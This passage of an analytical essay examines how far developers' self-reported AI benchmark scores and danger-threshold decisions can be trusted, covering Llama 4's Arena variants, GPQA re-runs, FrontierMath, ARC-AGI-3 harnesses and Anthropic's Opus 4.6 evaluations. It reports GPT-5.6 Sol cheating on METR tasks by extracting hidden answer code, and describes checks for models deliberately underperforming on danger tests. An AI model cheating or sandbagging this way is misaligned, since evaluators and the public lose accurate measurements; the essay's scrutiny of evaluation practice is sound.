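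$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published score is the logarithm of a model's strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, but a 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4%, so voters can barely tell apart models that are next to each other on the leaderboard.

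A high Arena rank was still very valuable. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. The rankings also seemed to come from thousands of strangers with no stake in the result, which made them more persuasive than a developer's claims about its own model.

### The version Meta entered and the version it released

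Llama 4 Maverick was the larger of the two models Meta released that day. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that it offered the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the Arena's name at the time. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this score put the chat version above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the version on the Arena, which Meta had labelled as optimised for conversation, differed from the one they had downloaded.

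Meta had disclosed the difference with the word "experimental", but a reader would hardly have guessed how much it mattered. On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. The Arena promised to test the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

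The drop of 30 places makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder points out that score differences on the leaderboard were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The research firm Artificial Analysis, whose index combines several standard tests, placed the released Maverick ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta's claim clearly overstated the released model's appeal to voters, but it is much less clear that it overstated the model's general ability.

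Formatting explains only part of the experimental version's success. With the Arena's optional adjustment for the length and layout of answers, the version fell from second to fifth. The adjustment does not cover tone or flattery, which might account for some of the remaining advantage.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a more serious rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality people were reporting to services that had not yet set the models up properly. That may explain some complaints, but it cannot explain the Arena result, because Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released.

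Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a 2026 interview with the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had reason to distance himself from a failure, but his account fits what Meta partly admitted in its announcement and suggests that the practice went beyond the Arena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing a different model for each test is not the same as training on the answers.

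### Counting the private tests

Singh and colleagues studied 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about 2 million votes. The Arena removed private tests from the data it published, so the researchers counted them with software that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025, asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" and recorded the replies. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 unreleased models whose replies named Meta or Llama, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The Arena let developers withdraw these models without publishing their scores.

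A model's statement about its own origin is imperfect evidence. Seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, code-named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", gave only one to four identifying replies each. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems named OpenAI or Google as their developer, and the researchers reassigned them on other grounds. The true number for Meta could therefore be somewhat different, although the Arena did not dispute the count in its long reply to the study. The comparison with other developers is weaker than the count, because the three months studied happened to include Meta's preparations for a launch. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" and no longer names Meta.

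Cohere had its own interest in the findings, since it could benefit if the study led the Arena to change its rules or made people trust its rankings less. It had entered models on the Arena since March 2024, and its researchers said openly that they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals.

One disputed figure shows how such an interest might affect a study even when its numbers are correct. The Arena objected to a claim that open-source models had received only 8.8% of its data, and said the correct share for open models was 40.9%. The study's current text gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which people can download but whose developers do not fully disclose how they were made. The total, 38.6%, is close to the Arena's figure. The two sides mostly disagreed about which category to emphasise,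 and each preferred the one that suited it.

### An experiment with identical models

To measure the benefit of private testing, Cohere's researchers entered two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names, without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

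The Arena correctly replied that the gap was statistical noise, since the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The published intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models measured that imprecisely would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer can benefit from this noise by always publishing the higher of two such scores, which will overstate its model by about 6 points on average.

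The scores of the two larger variants differed by a little over two standard errors, so one was probably better at winning votes. If that one were published, its higher score would partly reflect a real difference between the variants.

### The best of 27

The benefit from choosing the best variant is therefore part real improvement and part luck. Suppose the true scores of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of $t$ around the family average, and the votes measure each score with random error of standard deviation $s$. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score is about $2\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above the family average.

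On average, a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of that lead is real, because the winner probably is one of the better variants. The rest is luck. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{real gain} \approx \frac{2t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{inflation} \approx \frac{2s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

If $t$ is 15 points and $s$ is 10, the winner measures about 36 points above average. It is truly better by 25 points, and the other 11 are inflation. For other numbers of variants, the same values of $t$ and $s$ give:

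| Variants tested | Winner's lead, in standard deviations | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 25 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28 | 12 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Testing ten yields more than three quarters of what testing 27 does.

The formula assumes that the variants are independent draws from the family. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses Meta's 27 variants as its reference case and shows that closely related models give a developer fewer effective chances at a high score. In its scenarios, 27 related variants increase the lead needed to be convincing only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, mainly because related models tend to get the same test questions wrong. That matters less on the Arena, where each variant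 gets different voters and questions, so chance affects each score largely independently. Seven nearly identical "unicorn-engines" would still give a developer less variety to choose from than seven unrelated models.

The study's simulation is hard to rely on because the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to a summary box, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The first increase would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second 27. The Arena complained that the original graph used an arbitrary spread, and it was right that the spread determines the result. The researchers also could not check the simulation against Meta's variants, because they never saw those variants' scores.

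### How large the luck could have been

The Arena put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula can check this, given an estimate of $s$. With $n$ votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and near 50% each percentage point is worth about 7 points of score. Ignoring ties, this gives

$$s \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

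With 3,000 votes, the standard error $s$ is about 6.3 points. If the 50 variants were equally good, choosing the best would inflate its score by about 14 points. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the inflation would be 11, which matches the Arena's figure. It is therefore reasonable to accept the Arena's estimate and reject a claim that luck alone adds 100 points.

The same method puts an upper limit on how much luck could have helped Meta. The Arena's practice was to list a model only after it had at least 2,000 votes, which makes $s$ about 8. Inflation is greatest when all the variants are equally good, and with 27 variants that maximum is $2s$, or about 16 points. In Cohere's test, 17 points spanned four models. Models are more tightly packed in some parts of the leaderboard than in others, but 16 points seems far too little to explain a fall from second place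 to 32nd. Most of the fall must have come from real differences between the experimental model and the released one.

The Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as new users vote. If the Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point inflation from 3,000 test votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. The inflation is therefore largest on launch day, when journalists and investors are paying most attention. New votes can correct a score only if the model that earned it stays on the leaderboard and is the one people can use, so they could not have made the experimental Maverick's score a fair description of the released model.

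### Better at what?

The Arena's most important argument was that any substantial rise in a score must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The formula partly supports this, since 25 of the 36 points in the example are real. But "real" here means only that the variant wins more votes from the Arena's users, which a developer can achieve with more accurate answers or with longer ones that have more emoticons.

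Singh and colleagues tried to measure this kind of specialisation by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against an older Llama model, while the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena objected that the contests used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The result therefore shouldn't be converted into Arena points, but it is still evidence that a model can improve markedly on Arena-style questions without learning anything that helps elsewhere, as seems to have happened with the experimental Maverick.

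Private tests can help a developer tailor its models to the Arena as well as select among variants, because each variant collects more of the Arena users' questions. Some of these questions recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer testing 27 variants could therefore learn more about next month's questions than a developer testing one.

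### New rules and a new business

The Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Access was probably more open than the study implied. Still, the researchers found no private tests from academic laboratories, and the Arena promised that its next policy would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. The existing rules did not state this, so a developer could easily have missed that it was allowed.

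The Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly, and to label a new score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stays until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants, but not exactly ten variants tested in parallel or many tested one after another.

The study's recommendations went further. They called for the Arena to publish every score, including those of variants that developers withdrew, and to cap private testing at a number such as three variants at once. By the table above, a cap of three would leave more than 40% of the inflation that 27 variants produce. Publishing every score would do more, because readers could then compare all the variants and discount the best score themselves. Willison suggested a footnote for each leading model that gives the number of variants and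 their scores. Without this information, readers cannot tell a developer that hid 26 scores from one that never had them, which is the problem in Dye's disclosure model.

The Arena has since acquired a commercial interest of its own. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it as an academic project, and it is now a company that sells services to the developers it ranks. Contrary Research describes the company's product as data on human preferences that organisations can use to judge how models perform in practice. A customer unhappy with its rank could take its money elsewhere, much as a company that pays for its own credit rating can look for a more lenient agency. But the data would lose most of its value if people came to believe that ranks were for sale.

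Customers do not cast the votes, but the Arena decides which models appear most often, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The Arena says it shows the best models more often to please its users, which is plausible, but the policy also benefits the largest developers. A fair test of whether the new interest biases the rankings would compare developers' ranks on the Arena with their ranks elsewhere, before and after they became customers. Outsiders could run this test only if they knew who the customers were and when each started paying.

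## Developers' benchmark scores and outside re-runs

Meta's Arena score came from a model that nobody could download. Most published benchmark scores, however, are for the model a developer releases, so outsiders can run the same test and check the score. On the best-studied test, their results match the developers' to within a few points. Larger differences come mainly from how a developer sets up a test and which rival scores it publishes beside its own. Outsiders also cannot learn about tests a developer chose not to report by re-running the ones it did.

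### Eight models on one science test

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The research institute Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
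| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

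Epoch checked each gap between a published score and its own re-run separately, found none statistically significant and concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. But with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a single gap has to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, so all eight checks could miss a 2-point bias shared by every developer. Averaging the gaps is more likely to detect such a bias. The average should leave out Mistral, because the company reported no GPQA score and Epoch used a third party's figure that it had endorsed.

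The other seven gaps average +1.1 points, and six of them are positive. Treating the developers' scores as exact, the standard error of that average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.2^2+3.2^2+2.6^2+2.0^2+2.8^2+2.7^2+3.2^2}}{7}\approx 1.0$$

The 95% range runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of the seven would be positive one time in 16.

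That range may be too wide. Epoch's standard errors seem to reflect mostly luck in which questions the benchmark contains. This luck alone would give a score of 73% on 198 questions a standard error of 3.2 points, which is Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of this luck cancels out of the gap between their scores. The seven gaps are indeed much closer together than the standard errors predict, and a range calculated from their scatter runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points. This weakly suggests a small upward bias, but seven models are too few to establish or rule out a bias of 0 to 3 points.

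A one-point gap could also arise because developers know how to prompt their own models, rather than from their interest in a high score. In a separate test, Epoch AI found that one OpenAI model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond across different prompts and randomness settings, though even that spread was not statistically significant.

The table covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, so it can't represent the whole industry. It omits, for example, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic claimed a score of 65%, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, which developers often do not publish.

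*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger comparison from the research fellowship programme SPAR, found a larger gap. It matched 194 published scores with independent ones and found the published scores 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 6.6. That range implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point among the seven above. This scatter suggests that many of the pairs compare different settings or even different versions of a model. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that an audit found the project's choice of models seriously biased towards reasoning variants. It also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0. The study gives good reason to doubt that scores on other benchmarks are as free of inflation as those on GPQA, but it is a poor measure of how much developers inflate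 them.

None of these comparisons would reveal that a model had seen the test questions in training, because it would score just as well when an outsider ran the test as when its developer did.

### FrontierMath and the score for o3

OpenAI had more ways to influence results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate check.

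Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this relationship. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch apologised after one of its contractors complained online that the mathematicians writing the problems had not known who was paying.

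When OpenAI unveiled o3, its research chief Mark Chen said that existing models scored under 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing used for each answer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and BusinessGhana reported that Epoch measured its score at about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or different problems. The December score covered 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means solving 45 of them. If the later set contained the earlier one, a model that still solved those 45 would score at least 15.5%, even if it failed every new problem. In that case, the change of problems cannot explain the whole drop.

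The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in computing power and changes to the model. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed". The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on another benchmark before its release, said the public version was a different model.

The drop is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, because a model that had memorised solutions would probably still have reproduced many of them on release. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the problems for training. That is weak protection, and The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for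 it until Epoch had tested the model on the problems it was holding back.

The 25% was probably a true score for a system that customers could not use. Chen announced that figure, but OpenAI's written results in December also included a lower one that matched what Epoch later found.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out by playing. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, and the score rose to 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above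 its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize said the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own features. ARC Prize also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had run Astra in its own harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference.

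| Comparison | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table (different harnesses) | 99.9% | 7.8% | 12.8 |
| Both in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8.0 |
| Both with OpenAI's settings (different puzzles) | 99.9% | 38.3% | 2.6 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public puzzles, where it scored higher. But five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history raised Sol's score on those puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI therefore knew how much these settings helped Sol when it published Sol's score without them.

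OpenAI had a good argument for using its own harness. ARC Prize's version discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, whereas OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise the history. For a customer, 99.9% may well be the more informative number. That argument would justify using the same settings for both OpenAI models, or labelling the difference in the table. Rivals might also gain from a better harness. Strands Agents says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 99.95%, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

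OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. In the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high", two levels lower. Picking the best of six levels therefore added 1.3 points, and Meta similarly gained by picking the best of its variants. Changing the harness at maximum effort added 36 points.

TNW reports that Fortune compared archived pages and found that OpenAI had changed five of its published figures after the launch. TNW says the changes mostly favoured Astra, but the ones it describes are more mixed. OpenAI lowered Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and then restored it to 4.2%. It also cut a rival's mathematics score from 87.8% to 78% before settling on 83%. But it doubled Sol's score on a hacking test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and raised two of Anthropic's health scores. OpenAI told Fortune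 that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs.

### Borrowed scores and missing settings

Developers have long compared scores obtained under different test conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on the knowledge test MMLU. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while the rival models it was compared with had not. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption, as it later did for Astra in a footnote.

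*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Developers re-ran the rival models under one setup in only eight reports, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Copying saves money and is sometimes unavoidable, but readers then can't tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because it was tested under more favourable conditions.

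Outsiders often lack the information to repeat a developer's test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed for a re-run, and the outsiders supplied only 16.6% of them.

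Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That figure doesn't show which organisations reported scores that were too high, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation. Among all the pairings with more than one kind of reporter, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold.

### Scoring a model that cheats

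Even a tester with nothing to sell can face a choice that greatly changes the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

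| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

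METR considered none of the three figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, and a tester that follows a standing rule cannot choose its preferred treatment after seeing the results. A developer without such a rule could have advertised whichever figure suited it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

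### The tests developers leave out

A developer can also look better by reporting nothing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They scored the coverage of each effect from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation detailed enough to interpret properly).

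Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. This gap overstates how much more open outsiders are. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, so an outside study that ignored bias would not have been counted as a zero on bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it ignored.

The change over time is better evidence, because a lack of methods cannot easily explain why a company would stop reporting what it already knew how to measure. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 among those released three years later, although the first figure covers only four models. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. A lack of methods may explain why only 8% of developers'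 reports mentioned labelling work.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that, in the current political climate, bias was something "we downplay", and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others gave more innocent reasons, such as too few staff and too few meaningful tests. The developers covered toxic and offensive content more than most other subjects, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations, which suggests that self-interest can also encourage testing.

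Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common each motive is. The study also counts missing reports, and although some may conceal a bad result, others mean that nobody ran a test. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the sample, but this doesn't seem to have helped their organisations. Hugging Face averaged 0.43 and EleutherAI 0.61, compared with 1.30 for Google.

Developers sometimes publish capability scores that show a rival ahead. OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, as 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also showed Astra behind Fable 5.1 on an overall index from Artificial Analysis. But the table had no separate rows for banking support or scientific programming, where, according to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor.

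## Developers' decisions that a model is below a danger threshold

Developers have an interest in high benchmark scores, but in low scores when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score on such a test can bring safeguards that make the product less useful or keep it off the market. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is identical to Claude Mythos 5 except that it does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic released an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to a strictly limited group. If their interests bias these decisions, developers are likely to conclude too often that their models lack a dangerous ability.

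### From a threat to a signature

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers test for danger. The developers identify a way a model could cause harm, design a safer *proxy task* that needs similar skills, try to get the model to do it, and act if it succeeds. In practice someone also has to choose a passing score, interpret the results and sign the decision. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much discretion each step leaves.

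One threat was that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 sets the threshold, called AI R&D-4, at a model that could take over all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects to this choice of definition on the grounds that a model could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still set the direction. Progress might then accelerate enormously without the model crossing the threshold.

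When a model fails a proxy task, a developer can treat the failure as evidence of safety, but this is justified only if the dangerous task requires the skill tested. The developer can treat a pass as inconclusive because the real task may be harder. Both inferences can be sound, but a developer that makes no others will never conclude from a score that a model is dangerous. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for showing that a model was below the threshold, said it would probably discontinue them, and relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

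The result also depends on elicitation. In one test of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up in Anthropic's standard scaffold (or harness) and a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speed-up and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. By that estimate, changing the scaffold raised the same model's result from the equivalent of just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week.

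When a model scores close to a danger threshold, whether it crosses can depend on whether the developer uses its average score or its best. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 45 difficult software problems and set the threshold at an average of 22.5 solved over ten runs. The model averaged 21.24. Anthropic reported the best run on most of its other tests of AI research, and by that measure a single run with 23 solved would have crossed the threshold. The result did not change what Anthropic had to do, because the company had already met the requirements attached to the threshold.

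Biology required more judgement. Opus 4.6 passed all six short computational biology tasks, the first Anthropic model to do so, and beat human experts on another test. It scored 60% on a set of "creative biology" questions; biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset of them. But in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and its users still made errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic decided that the model was below its higher threshold for weapons, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like.

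Anthropic's testing teams write a report, a separate internal team criticises it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body, recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Anthropic has some separation between its teams, but not at the top, because the chief executive is also responsible for selling the model. The Pentagon's test director, by contrast, does not report to the service that is buying the weapon.

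### How much weak elicitation can hide

Developers' tests have sometimes shown far less than a model could do. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous hacking skills, but Meta's low score was not good evidence of that.

The number of attempts matters as well. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt. It later allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. If each task were a simple pass or fail and the attempts were independent, a model with a 15% chance of success would succeed at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time:

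$$1-(1-0.15)^8 \approx 0.73$$

Counting the best of several attempts is usually better for a danger test, because someone with a harmful purpose can try repeatedly and keep what works. Counting only a single attempt may be fairer for a product whose users expect the first answer to be right.

Anthropic has also reported a much lower score than an outside evaluator did. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, and the difference may have an innocent explanation. Still, Anthropic's engineers should know better than METR how to get good work out of Claude, and that expertise should have given Anthropic the higher score.

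A model might also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately holds back. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for this. The company drew 1,000 transcripts from its danger tests and asked another Claude model to look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. The sample included transcripts from a version trained without the usual safeguards, which makes refusals less likely to depress the scores. The check is useful, but it cannot detect abilities that a better scaffold would have brought out.

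### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published some of the industry's most detailed safety reports, but these mostly did not explain why the test results meant that the models were safe. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of OpenAI's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 equalled or beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold, without explaining what result would have put it above.

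Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet consistently get someone through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The company supported this with six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) supplied the missing scores. Gemini beat the human experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one of the six. A model can beat experts at multiple choice and still be little use in a laboratory, but DeepMind needed to make that argument.

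Reed and his two co-authors, who had all helped write STREAM, checked the three reports against its 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion independently, and the group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for one with long written answers about biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

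Some omissions were easy to fix, since for 16 of 23 STREAM criteria at least one company had disclosed at least part of the information. But no company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. The last two omissions matter most here, because a reader cannot tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacked the capability or because its developer hardly tried to elicit it, or whether any score would have stopped the release.

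In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of a virology test with a single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later used a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Because OpenAI chose the easier format, readers of its report would not have seen this improvement. This was not necessarily OpenAI's fault, because the makers published their recommended method after the report came out.

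Developers may leave out details to avoid helping attackers or rivals, so an incomplete report does not prove that the testing was weak. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers who withhold details for this reason give them in full to a third party, which could then vouch for the elicitation.

### What changed in 2026

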